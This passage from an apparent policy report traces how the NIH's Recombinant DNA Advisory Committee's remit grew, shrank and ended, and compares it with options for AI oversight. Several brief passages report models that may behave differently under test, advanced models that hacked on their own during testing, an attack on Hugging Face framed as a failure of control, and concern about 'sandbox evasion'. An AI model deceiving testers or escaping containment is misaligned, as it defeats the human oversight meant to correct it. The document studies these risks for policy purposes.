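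Borrowing staff also weakens the argument for a new body. If a body's first experts shape it for decades, staff from the national laboratories would shape this one. Some of those laboratories help maintain nuclear weapons, which do not change their behaviour when tested. Their habits might suit secure computing very well but be poorly suited to studying deceptive models, which may behave differently under test. The new body could instead recruit specialists in AI safety, but it would have to compete for them with the companies and the government's existing testing centre.

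Legal powers can make up for some of the trust that a new body lacks. A new programme that can demand a model's weights would have a stronger right of access on its first day than an older centre has under a voluntary agreement. It would still need the developer's engineers to explain how the system works, and a company that cooperates only to avoid a fine may explain as little as possible.

Separate bodies also have separate remits, and some risks may not fit within just one. The National Academies found that responsibility for synthetic cells is spread across several agencies and policies, which has left gaps and overlaps. If one body oversaw criminal misuse of AI and another oversaw loss of control, each would need the other's results on hacking skills, and a law that created the second body would have to specify what each must share.

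To give the new department enough time, Sanders and Casar's bill would pause the development of advanced AI until the department was running and had written its rules. Scientists studying recombinant DNA set a precedent when they announced a pause in July 1974 and kept it until the Asilomar conference the following February. But most of those scientists worked at universities and cooperated with one another, while the leading AI developers are competing companies. Casar has acknowledged, according to Roll Call, that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The new department would get the time it needs only if Congress passed the pause, which is the most disputed part of the plan.

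## The case for narrow remits and for closing bodies whose work is done

Extending an old body and creating a new one both add special oversight. Some people think governments should more often reduce it. In their view, an oversight body should do one job well, hand over parts of its remit to ordinary regulators as they learn to manage the risk, and close when nothing left needs special treatment.

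Advocates of narrow remits worry about bodies that keep growing instead of closing. If a body takes on a new use of a technology that another agency already regulates, researchers have to fill in two sets of forms and wait for two decisions. Once a body has finished its first job, its members and staff also have good reasons to find it another.

The RAC was in this position by 1982. Laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe and, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts, the committee's work was in some ways winding down. Then *Splicing Life*, a report by a presidential commission outside NIH, suggested that the RAC might review attempts to put DNA into patients, and the committee took on the work. That the suggestion came from outside weakens the charge that the RAC was perpetuating itself. If NIH had closed the RAC in 1982, it would soon have had to find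 other reviewers for the first gene therapy trials.

### The argument for ending gene therapy reviews

In August 2018 Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Scott Gottlieb, the head of the FDA, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the RAC should stop reviewing gene therapy trials. They no longer saw enough evidence that the risks were "entirely unique and unpredictable" (Mezher 2018, *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies*). The FDA had approved three gene therapies, and oversight of medical research in general had improved, with a public register of trials and revised rules protecting volunteers. Collins and Gottlieb concluded that the tools regulators used in other fields now suited gene therapy.

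They also complained of duplication, because researchers had to send trial plans, amendments, annual reports and reports of serious harm to both agencies. MDedge's *Feds aim to streamline gene therapy oversight* quotes their remark that such overlaps "affect no other field in biomedical research". Scientists had objected for years. The science writer Patricia Dimond reports one complaint that overregulation was "crippling progress" in gene therapy.

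By 2018, though, the RAC itself could not have been delaying many trials. Mezher reports that after NIH limited the committee's reviews to exceptional cases in 2016, it examined only three of the 275 plans researchers submitted. That supports the view that few trials still needed special review. It also suggests that most of the remaining burden was paperwork, which NIH could have cut while keeping the occasional public review.

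In *The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done* (2018), the gene therapy researcher James Wilson praised the committee but argued that the FDA and hospitals' own review boards could now handle safety without it. He or his collaborators had presented ten trials to the RAC. He thought its public meetings had been essential in the early years, because nobody could accuse scientists of experimenting in secret. But he had also seen the RAC give public advice that conflicted with the FDA's confidential advice. FDA staff at the meetings could not legally discuss what they had told him, and the conflict was hard to resolve, which delayed trials.

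In *Sunset on the RAC*, two former RAC members, Kahn and Mastroianni, agreed that it might be time to "declare the victory", but they were bothered that nobody had set criteria for ending special oversight. They listed the features that had once justified it for gene therapy: novelty, public concern, great uncertainty, serious risks to patients and the people around them, the difficulty of getting meaningful consent from very ill people, and a shortage of experts. NIH had no agreed way to decide how many of these had to fade before the reviews could stop. They warned that without such criteria, people would be more reluctant to start special oversight of the next technology. This is probably the best argument for closing bodies, because it should also appeal to people who want more oversight.

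### What the critics thought NIH was giving up

Paul Gelsinger, whose son Jesse died in a trial that Wilson led, believed by contrast that a second reviewer with the same data as the FDA might have saved Jesse's life. In a comment that NIH (2018) published, he wrote that the FDA already had data that should have stopped the trial at a tenth of the dose Jesse received. The RAC existed at the time, but by his account it was not getting information about the trial as it went on. His argument therefore supports having a second reviewer with full access to the evidence.

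Even Wilson regretted losing the safety data that the RAC had made public. The RAC had required researchers to disclose findings such as liver damage from a virus that many trials used to carry genes into cells. The FDA has to keep such findings confidential, and companies publish less than universities do. NIH also closed its database of gene therapy trials. One specialist told Melinda Young in 2019 that the database's few users would download everything before it went offline.

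The FDA was already reviewing gene therapy trials, and David Emery, who had chaired local biosafety committees for more than 300 institutions, supported ending the RAC's reviews. But nobody had taken over the RAC's work of publishing information about the trials. Emery warned NIH that the general register of trials did not require researchers to identify a trial as gene therapy or to name the type of virus they used.

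*The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (Hammond, 2020), a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network, made the broader objection that NIH had used duplication in one part of the RAC's work as a reason to end all of it. The committee had also discussed risky laboratory experiments and changes to the NIH Guidelines, and the FDA's review of medicines did not replace either function. Without the RAC, a local committee that was unsure about an experiment could no longer ask for a public review by national experts, and a member who disagreed with colleagues had nowhere to appeal. Most local committees consist almost entirely of professors from the institution whose work they judge, and they rarely meet in public.

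National review continued for experiments that might create dangerous pandemic pathogens, but a government group conducted it in private and did not publish its members' names. The RAC's official successor, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), gave NIH general advice on new technologies and did not review individual experiments.

Hammond complained that many of the RAC's experts depended on NIH grants, and that in over 40 years NIH had never cut off an institution's recombinant DNA funding for breaking the rules. He wanted an independent agency with legal power over both public and private laboratories. His evidence supports a stronger national body more than it supports keeping the RAC as it was.

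In *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies*, Cargill (2026) focused more on social and ethical questions. She argued that the 2019 changes had removed three national mechanisms, for guidance, monitoring and review, and that this had worrying consequences beyond gene therapy. Her test case was xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissues into people. An animal infection could pass to the patient and then to relatives or the wider public, so people who never agreed to the operation would share its risks. A hospital board can ask whether the patient understands the danger but has no obvious authority to accept it for everyone else. Cargill thought that xenotransplantation met NExTRAC's criteria for discussion and that the committee had neglected it.

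Lawrence Gostin, who had chaired the Institute of Medicine's review of the RAC, replied with colleagues in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. They pointed out that NExTRAC had named xenotransplantation as a possible topic at its first meeting, but had never had the resources to cover every technology that met its criteria. They also said that NExTRAC's work on gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a wild population, had led to recent changes in the NIH Guidelines. That counts against Hammond's view that such an advisory committee could not deal with gene drives.

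Gostin and his colleagues largely agreed with Cargill on the main point. They considered gene therapy itself no longer novel, but noted that the FDA has no power to weigh questions of social values. They wanted a reformed NExTRAC or another public forum, with enough money to meet continuously, and thought an advisory body was unlikely to slow research.

### Testing AI only for security threats

For AI, a narrow remit would confine government testing to security threats that testers can measure, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testers can compare one model's results with another's and warn the people who defend computer networks. Loss of control, which has no accepted measure, would stay outside the remit. Courts, existing regulators and better defences would deal with the other risks.

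The best-known support for this approach is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adapt. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the risk might be zero and that more research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question.

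Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to catch dangerous systems early. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tries to steal them, and its owners shut it down long before anyone gives it more important work. A system might behave well until it gained power, but they consider such deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

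Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree about these dangers, so they recommend resilience, meaning preparations that limit harm when something goes wrong. These include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also prefer several regulators to one in charge of everything, which fits well with narrow remits. But they describe checks for deception as a standard part of evaluating powerful models, so their argument does not support limiting a testing centre to security threats and leaving out loss of control.

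Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify stopping companies from releasing some products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that government action needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their tools, or bypasses the normal legislative process. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild by this standard, and useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. They consider licensing far more drastic and doubt it would achieve much, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

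Their example from computer security is software that automatically searches other software for flaws. It has outperformed people for years and is free to everyone, including attackers, but defenders have used it to make systems safer. They admit that teenagers could bring down major websites during a period of the early internet, and that resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has been poor at providing. Leaving the remaining risks to resilience could therefore mean, in practice, that nobody deals with them.

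### The dispute in 2026

People who think that fear of rogue AI distorts policy kept making their case after the attack on Hugging Face. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety fears had taken over the public debate in September and that talk of superintelligent machines misdirects public concern. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported that some Republicans in Congress objected that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws. Democrats wanted new safeguards because advanced models had carried out hacks on their own during tests.

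Those hacks pose a problem for a security-only remit. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that bad behaviour would show up before anyone trusted a system with important work. In a sense it did, since the companies were still testing, but the tests did not contain it. The attack on Hugging Face was both a cyberattack and a failure of control, so it would be hard to write a remit that covered one and left out the other.

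Some politicians are already addressing risks beyond misuse. A House bill proposed in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for stricter tests of security threats and of "sandbox evasion" (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A sandbox is a sealed-off computer environment in which testers try to contain a model.

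Courts and regulators also cannot respond to failures they never hear about, so even people who prefer existing law have reason to want compulsory reporting. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warned that American state laws may be poorly suited to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and found important limits in the European Union's reporting duty. It pointed to two other incidents that came to light only later, one of them a breach of an Australian government health portal.

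People who reject the idea that AI is a normal technology do not necessarily support tighter controls. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that a technology can be unlike earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually at first. But it partly accepts their policies, arguing that it is even more important not to slow down defenders if the technology is abnormal.

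### Known risks and worse ones

The case for closing an oversight body often mixes two claims: that people now understand a risk well enough to review it less, and that no worse risk is coming. Experience with gene therapy can support reviewing it less, but it is not evidence about what scientists will do next.

Collins distinguished between the two. In November 2019, seven months after NIH ended the RAC's reviews, he called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing, according to ASGCT's *NIH's Collins Calls for Germline Gene Editing Moratorium at Policy Summit*. A Chinese scientist had announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, which Collins called "remarkably naive and indefensible". Nancy King, a former RAC member, drew a similar distinction, telling Young that adding genes to patients' cells was no longer novel enough to sustain the RAC, but that "gene editing has changed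 the landscape".

A committee can sort technologies this way instead of treating a whole field as safe or dangerous. The political scientist Kenneth Oye did so at NExTRAC's first meeting in his slides, *The Case for Proactive and Adaptive Consideration of Risks and Benefits* (Oye, 2019). He listed ordinary gene therapy as possible "business-as-usual", and xenotransplantation, inherited gene editing and gene drives as possibly unique risks.

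Regulators may need a way to return even a familiar risk to closer review. When Collins accepted the Institute of Medicine's advice to cut back the RAC's work, he promised that NIH's director could still send a gene therapy study to the committee if there was any doubt about its safety. The 2018 proposal dropped that safeguard. According to Haseltine's *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates*, officials in Washington are now considering adopting parts of China's faster route to early trials, and critics fear that this would remove a layer of protection for patients.

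Long experience of testing for cyberattacks might similarly justify handing routine AI tests to an ordinary security agency, but it would not show that AI systems will stay under control. Narayanan does not claim that they will. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he said that his framework holds "unless and until" past patterns break, for example because AI improves itself. He and two colleagues have since started a research organisation that plans to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they want early warning of such a break.

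Other writers doubt that a warning would leave enough time. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity now to oversee very advanced AI, because nobody knows what it will be able to do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises waiting for observed harm, and cites as an example the California governor Gavin Newsom, who insisted on empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill.

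A government can give its oversight bodies narrow remits and still guard against new dangers, provided that another body has the job of looking for them. In American biology, NExTRAC was supposed to do that job. NIH closed it in 2025, promising to continue public discussion through unspecified "alternative avenues".

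## How the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's remit grew, shrank and ended

The choice between extending an old oversight body and building a new one depends partly on whether the remits of such bodies have changed along with the technologies they oversee. The RAC is a useful case because NIH changed the committee's remit many times between 1974 and 2019 and published its reasons for most of the changes.

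The committee's remit expanded to cover two new uses of genetic engineering, treating patients and releasing altered organisms outdoors. The committee prepared well for gene therapy but badly for outdoor releases, and it eventually lost responsibility for both. NIH never asked it to review experiments for a new class of risk. Many of the later changes to its remit had less to do with the technology than with impatient researchers, the stronger legal powers of other agencies and, at the end, a drive to cut costs.

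| Year | Change | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | NIH creates the RAC and issues the NIH Guidelines | Fear of laboratory accidents | National rules that depend on NIH funding |
| 1982–85 | Extension to gene therapy | *Splicing Life* and the prospect of human trials | Guidance ready before the first trial |
| 1985–86 | Handover of outdoor releases | Lawsuit over frost-preventing bacteria | Agencies with statutory powers take over |
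| 1995 | Handover of routine gene therapy trials | Delays and duplicate reviews | FDA alone approves them |
| 1996–97 | Loss of approval power | NIH plan to abolish the RAC | RAC survives as an adviser |
| 2000 | Partial recovery | Death of Jesse Gelsinger | Earlier reviews and more safety data |
| 2016 | Narrower criteria for review | Institute of Medicine's advice | About 1% of trials qualify |
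| 2019 | Conversion to NExTRAC | NIH's wish to end duplication | General advice only |
| 2025 | Closure | Cost cutting | NIH staff and local committees remain |

### A committee for laboratory accidents

In the early 1970s, some people feared that an altered organism would give laboratory staff or their neighbours a new disease or cancer. Others worried about patients in future trials, or about later generations who might inherit genetic changes. Most of the early discussion was about the laboratory, according to the Institute of Medicine, and the RAC's first tasks reflected this. The National Academy of Sciences committee that called for a pause in 1974 wanted a body to oversee experiments on the hazards, find ways to stop altered molecules from spreading and write guidelines for researchers. NIH set up the RAC that October.

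Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines in 1976, thought special oversight was right because nobody knew how large the danger was. He later wrote that such uncertainty "will occur again in some areas of scientific research" and that the first response should be the same. Although he stated this as a general principle, the committee's remit covered a single technique.

One of the RAC's first acts was to help set conditions for research grants. Every institution had to create a "biohazard review committee", later renamed an institutional biosafety committee, to check that its laboratories were safe. These local committees did most of the routine work, which is probably why NIH could later remove the RAC and keep the rest of the system.

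According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), members of Congress proposed bills that would have turned the guidelines into regulations, applied them to privately funded research and created a national commission, which would have reduced the influence of NIH and its scientists. None of the bills became law, and the guidelines' reach still depended on NIH funding when the RAC ended.

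In practice the guidelines reached somewhat further. Other federal agencies and some private funders made their grantees follow them, and companies often voluntarily submitted gene therapy trials to the committee, partly because the hospitals running the trials took NIH money. But in 1980 colleagues learned that an American investigator had attempted gene transfer in Italy and Israel to avoid the committee. The experiment failed, and the investigator lost access to NIH funding.

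The committee's membership changed more than its powers did. Fredrickson proposed that nonscientists should hold a third of the seats, and ethicists, theologians and university presidents joined. By the mid-1990s the RAC had 14 scientists and nine public representatives, according to Brown's *Zooming Through Review*. As a federal advisory committee, it also had to announce its meetings, hold them in public and publish detailed transcripts. The public members and open meetings did little to help contain bacteria, but they became useful once the committee had to judge experiments on people.

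Meanwhile, the feared accidents did not happen, and from 1978 NIH repeatedly relaxed its containment requirements and exempted whole groups of experiments. By the early 1980s the RAC had spare capacity and an established way of discussing difficult research in public.

### A head start on gene therapy

*Splicing Life*, a 1982 report by a presidential commission, rejected the idea that splicing human genes opened "a Pandora's box" but called for closer oversight of the ethics of gene therapy. NIH responded in 1984 by creating what became the Human Gene Therapy Subcommittee, chaired by the ethicist LeRoy Walters. The next year the subcommittee drafted *Points to Consider*, a set of more than 100 questions about the science and ethics of a trial for any researcher who wanted to put genes into patients. NIH revised the questions after public comment and later made them part of the guidelines.

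The RAC approved a human trial in 1988, three years after the subcommittee finished its draft. The trial was meant to trace cells in the patient's body by adding a marker gene to them, not to cure anyone. The doctors delayed their own approval because they were reluctant to hand over safety data they hoped to publish. The next trial the RAC approved tested gene transfer for severe combined immunodeficiency, an inherited disease that leaves children almost defenceless against infection.

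The RAC had several advantages in taking on gene therapy. An outside commission had raised the subject years before anyone was ready to treat a patient, so the subcommittee had time to write new questions instead of stretching rules about laboratory containment. Most of the hospitals likely to run trials belonged to universities with NIH grants, so the existing funding conditions applied to them. There was also little demand for a rival body. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that existing procedures were adequate for treatments that did not cause inheritable changes.

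Gene therapy is better described as a new use of recombinant DNA than as a new class of risk, although it comes closer to one than any other change to the RAC's remit because it called for clinical and ethical knowledge that the first members did not have. The danger still came from well-meaning scientists whose work might have unintended effects. Reviewers could ask them for data and usually expect honest answers, which they could not do with someone planning an attack. The subcommittee also limited its guidance to changes to the patient's own body, leaving out changes that children would inherit, which were furthest from its experience.

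Some of the RAC's new work also came from its own members. In the early 1990s, one member persuaded the committee to examine reports of harm from gene therapy trials, although it had not been designed to follow patients after a trial began. From 1997, NIH published tables of these reports with the committee's minutes.

### The frost-preventing bacteria

The RAC had much more trouble with outdoor releases. The first guidelines banned the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment, but a 1978 revision let NIH's director make exceptions. Scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for one. They had removed the gene that lets certain common bacteria help ice form on leaves, and they hoped to protect crops from frost by spraying them with the altered bacteria. The director approved a field test on the RAC's advice, and a campaign group, the Foundation on Economic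 Trends, sued to stop it.

In February 1985 a federal appeals court ruled that NIH had not adequately assessed whether the release needed a full environmental impact statement, according to the summary in ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported that the court stopped the Berkeley test until NIH had done a proper assessment but lifted a wider ban on NIH's approval of such experiments. That June a lower court said NIH could review companies' proposals for outdoor releases but had no duty to do so.

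NIH therefore kept the right to oversee releases, but it had lost much of its credibility, and other agencies had better legal tools. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could treat an altered bacterium that protected crops as a pesticide and require a permit, whoever funded the research. The foundation challenged one of these permits too, but this time the court upheld the permit in March 1986, as ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) records. Three months later the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided responsibility for genetically engineered products among the EPA, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture under existing laws.

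Outdoor release, like gene therapy, was a new use of a familiar technique, but the RAC was less prepared to review it. The legal opinion in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* describes the RAC as composed mainly of "eminent scientists in the field", meaning recombinant DNA. Their rules were about keeping organisms inside a laboratory, but to judge the Berkeley test they had to predict what the bacteria would do outside it, which is a question for ecologists. Before the first gene therapy trials, the RAC had spent years writing suitable questions, with an ethicist in charge. NIH did no comparable work before it approved the release, and a court noted the lack of preparation.

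Other agencies' new rules left the RAC unsure of its role. Morgan reported in *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* (*The Scientist*) that biologists added to the difficulty by inventing new ways to make DNA in quantity and put it into cells. A remit that names one laboratory method gets harder to apply as scientists find other ways to do the same thing. NIH adapted slowly, and its guidelines did not cover synthetic genetic material until 2013.

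### How the FDA took over gene therapy

The FDA first claimed a role in gene therapy in 1984 and a larger one in 1986. For some years researchers needed approval from both the FDA and NIH. This was manageable while trials were rare, but in the early 1990s the RAC began to receive many similar proposals, each of which might also need approval from several local boards. In 1993 NIH introduced a faster route for trials that seemed to pose little risk. A few RAC members sent written comments between meetings, and NIH staff gave the approval.

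The decisive push came from people seeking treatments for AIDS. BioCentury's *Pending RAC changes* (1994) reported that a national task force looking for obstacles to AIDS drug development had recommended merging the NIH and FDA reviews. The RAC voted for the change in March 1995 (NIH, 1995). From then on, the committee reviewed only trials that involved a new way of delivering genes or a new target disease, and the FDA alone approved the rest (NIH, 1996).

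This vote suggests that oversight bodies don't always cling to their work, though the committee was under pressure. Brown reports that researchers were anxious for faster decisions, and quotes one company's research director, Barrie Carter, who was glad to see the end of "silly case-by-case review". The RAC continued to review unfamiliar trials, such as gene therapy on a fetus in the womb or with a new vector (the carrier, often a disabled virus, that takes a gene into cells).

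Later in 1995 a group of outside experts led by the geneticist Inder Verma endorsed this arrangement. They thought that gene therapy still differed enough from other research to deserve public scrutiny, but that the RAC should concentrate on trials that raised special concerns. In July 1996 Harold Varmus, the NIH director who had appointed the group, went much further than it had advised and proposed abolishing the RAC.

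CancerNetwork reported that Varmus considered the committee unnecessary because the FDA could handle all new proposals. He wanted to replace it with a panel of six to ten standing members, which, according to BioWorld, would not review or vote on individual trials. NIH's formal notice, *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), presented the plan as the continuation of an old policy, stating that NIH had "continuously relinquished oversight" of parts of the field as they matured.

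The argument that the field had matured was reasonable for laboratory work with recombinant DNA, which by then had a two-decade safety record, but much weaker for gene therapy. The FDA had approved no gene therapy products by 1996, and still had approved none when the Institute of Medicine examined the subject in 2013. Regulators had become used to the paperwork of early trials, but nobody yet knew how well or how safely the treatments would work.

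Members of the public objected to the plan, and NIH compromised. From December 1996, each proposal went through a quick initial check, and the RAC publicly discussed only those that raised important new scientific, safety, ethical or social questions (NIH, 1999). The committee survived, but in 1997 NIH ended its power to approve trials. Researchers at institutions with NIH funding still had to submit their plans, and the RAC could still criticise them, but only the FDA and the local committees could stop a trial.

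### What Jesse Gelsinger's death changed

The RAC still had the power to approve trials when it approved the one in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999, so its later loss of that power does not explain why it failed to protect him. Inquiries by the FDA, the University of Pennsylvania and a federal office that protects research volunteers found problems in the reporting of serious harm, in what the FDA shared with NIH and the RAC, and in the researchers' financial interests.

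From 2000 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) held its public reviews before local boards made their decisions, rather than after, so the boards could use its advice, for example on whether a consent form was clear enough. NIH and the FDA agreed to coordinate reports of harm, and in 2004 NIH opened a public database of gene therapy trials. The RAC's clinical members formed a safety board that met every three months to look for patterns across trials. By 2013 the safety board was reading every report of serious harm that might be connected to a treatment, along with summaries of more than 400 amendments and annual reports. NIH officials compared it to a national version of the safety committees that monitor individual clinical trials.

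The RAC thus regained some influence and probably knew more about current trials than ever before, but it did not regain the power to approve them. Congress held hearings after the death but passed no legislation, and the FDA kept the authority it had gained in the 1990s.

### Three tests for an exceptional trial

By 2013 the RAC was choosing about a fifth of new gene therapy trials for public review, and NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether it should review any. The institute's answer was Recommendation 4-1, which the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) sets out in full. It would reserve public review for trials that other reviewers, such as the FDA and local boards, could not assess adequately. A trial would also have to meet at least one of three criteria:

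1. It uses a new vector, genetic material or delivery method in people for the first time, so the risk is unknown.
2. Its safety data come from a new kind of preclinical test, such as a new animal model, whose value nobody has confirmed.
3. Its vector, gene or delivery method may have toxic effects that are not widely known, which would make it hard for other bodies to judge.

The second criterion was also meant to help scientists outside the trial, who could learn from a public review whether to trust a new animal model.

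Two trials from 2013 show how the criteria would work. In one, doctors planned to inject a self-replicating virus into the blood of patients with brain tumours. In an earlier study that put the same virus into the brain, one patient developed a fever and a partial lung collapse, with large amounts of virus in the blood. The reviewers thought this trial might qualify under the third criterion. The other would deliver a gene to the brain and spinal cord of children with giant axonal neuropathy, a fatal nerve disease. The RAC had selected it partly because the patients were children. Under the new criteria their age would not count, but the trial would still qualify because nobody had tested the gene or the route in people.

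The criteria also left out new diseases and the first use of gene transfer to enhance healthy people. The reviewers accepted that these could raise important questions but thought other agencies could deal with them in individual trials. NIH's director could still send the RAC any trial that raised serious social or ethical concerns.

The director would also choose which trials the RAC reviewed. Until then the RAC had chosen them itself, and the institute wanted to end the committee's role as "a self-perpetuating body". The change sensibly guards against a committee that invents work for itself, but it also stops the people with the most expertise from following up a worry that officials do not share.

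NIH adopted criteria of this kind in 2016. In its account of the 2019 changes, NIH said that 1% of trials had met them, and took the low figure as evidence that local committees could manage without the RAC. But the figure depends on who applied the criteria as well as on how risky the trials were. One commenter on the later proposal suggested that RAC members might have chosen more trials if given the chance.

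The criteria had a more basic limitation for a committee that might have to deal with new kinds of danger. They were based on technical novelty in a vector, gene or animal model, so they worked well for identifying new ways a treatment could harm a patient, but deliberate misuse of a familiar vector would meet none of them.

### A wider subject and weaker powers

The final notice of the 2019 changes (NIH, 2019) ended the review of trials and removed the RAC's role in laboratory biosafety, the job for which NIH had created it 45 years earlier. NIH received only 43 comments on the proposal. Some commenters wanted the committee's functions to stay in the guidelines because a charter would protect them less well, a concern that looks shrewd in hindsight. NIH replied that agencies normally describe such committees in charters, and that it would still consult the renamed committee, NExTRAC, when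 it needed to.

On paper, NExTRAC had a much broader remit than the RAC. Its charter, on NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee* page, covers the scientific, safety, ethical and social issues of any emerging biotechnology, but only issues "for which the NIH requests advice or guidance". The committee had up to 25 voting members and met about twice a year. According to the latest charter, it cost roughly $421,000 a year, including staff.

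NExTRAC produced four reports, but nobody had to submit a project to it. The first report, in 2020, proposed a way of choosing topics. The others dealt with gene drives (2021), the personal data that medical researchers collect through new devices and software (2023), and involving the public in clinical research (2025). The data report came closest to addressing a new class of risk, since privacy harms have different causes from infections and require different experts.

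The gene drive report had the clearest effect on the rules. NIH proposed amendments two years after it appeared and published the final version in April 2024. The amendments took effect that September, three years after the report. NIH (2024) set minimum containment for laboratory work with gene drives, explained how to assess their risks, and gave local committees and safety officers new duties. An advisory committee with no power of its own had helped extend the local committees' remit to a new technology. But the amendments covered only research in contained settings, so the danger they addressed was still accidental escape.

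### The closure of NExTRAC

The records of the committee's last months are confusing. According to a news extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, emailed members in May 2025 to say that the committee was closing. *Trump 2.0*, a study of health advisory committees by the consumer group Public Citizen, dates the termination to June. On 10 September, NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025), a notice over Bhattacharya's name, announced that NIH was re-establishing the committee because its work was in the public interest. NIH filed a new two-year charter on 24 September, and the committee held its last meeting five days later.

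The most likely explanation is that NExTRAC had a report to finish and, as a federal advisory committee, needed a valid charter to meet. The meeting lasted two hours and, according to the agenda in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee* (2025), began with a session to recognise the committee's accomplishments. Bhattacharya praised the report and told members that the closure did not represent "a diminished commitment by me to seek advice".

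Public Citizen found that the government's database of advisory committees lists cost cutting as the reason for the closure. The health department closed 75 of its 273 advisory committees that year, 49 of them at NIH. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that an executive order in February 2025 had called for such cuts to reduce government waste. Nothing in these records suggests that NIH thought biotechnology had become less risky. The people who warned in 2018 about relying on a charter were right that it offered little protection, although an administration determined to save money could have amended the guidelines too.

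The timing was also odd, because NIH was closing the successor to the committee that had written the guidelines while starting their largest revision in nearly 50 years. The revision, which NIH (2025) called a comprehensive effort to modernise its biosafety rules, began on 9 September, the day before the re-establishment notice appeared.

### The 2026 draft policy

NIH released its draft replacement for the guidelines on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026, and the new rules would take effect six months after publication.

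The draft covers any biohazard that might endanger human health, which largely solves the problem of a remit that names one technique. Its definition of genetic modification includes changes made with radiation or chemicals, or by growing a virus repeatedly until it mutates. Researchers would need NIH's approval to work with a new organism if no official guidance gave a safety level for it. The draft's examples of such organisms include ones designed with the help of AI.

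In other places the remit would shrink. According to NIH (2026), the draft policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants, or plant diseases that do not affect people. Local committees, which now have to approve every gene therapy trial, would approve only those with particular risks, such as a product that can copy itself, insert itself into a patient's DNA or pass out of the body. But they would also approve trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. A single member could approve some lower-risk experiments for the committee.

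The draft would also rebuild part of what the RAC used to do. Institutions would have to post their committees' minutes and all incident reports online. A new National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center would collect information about accidents and near misses from many laboratories and look for patterns, much as the RAC's safety board did for gene therapy. To encourage honesty, NIH promises not to punish institutions based on what they volunteer to the centre, unless an infection or a release has occurred. But NIH staff would decide the hardest cases, and the draft's list of NIH's responsibilities does not include a national committee to discuss difficult experiments in public.

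The draft is broad, but it mostly extends the rules to more sources of the same danger. NIH describes risk assessment as a way to judge the likelihood and severity of an accidental exposure or release, which is close to what the RAC's founders had in mind. The few provisions on security would have local committees decide on protective measures "when appropriate" and require high-containment laboratories to report security problems and discrepancies in their pathogen stocks if these might affect public health. NIH had evidently not settled how to handle biosecurity, because it asked the public how to deal with "any biosecurity challenges". It also asked how to persuade institutions without NIH funding to follow the policy voluntarily.

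## When the new danger was deliberate misuse or a pandemic

NIH has been uncertain about biosecurity since it first issued its guidelines. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft statement of the guidelines' likely effects on the environment, listed deliberate misuse among its topics, but the guidelines dealt with accidents. Talbot, an NIH official, described their physical and biological containment measures in his 1983 history of the guidelines. Those measures are not much use against a scientist who intends harm.

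Many experts believed that a treaty already covered the problem. In March 1977, the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson chaired a workshop at a National Academy of Sciences forum on recombinant DNA. Meselson's *Summary Report of Workshop 6* (1977) recorded the group's view that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited any military use of the technique. The same argument prevailed in the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) five years later.

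### The 1982 proposal to ban weapons work

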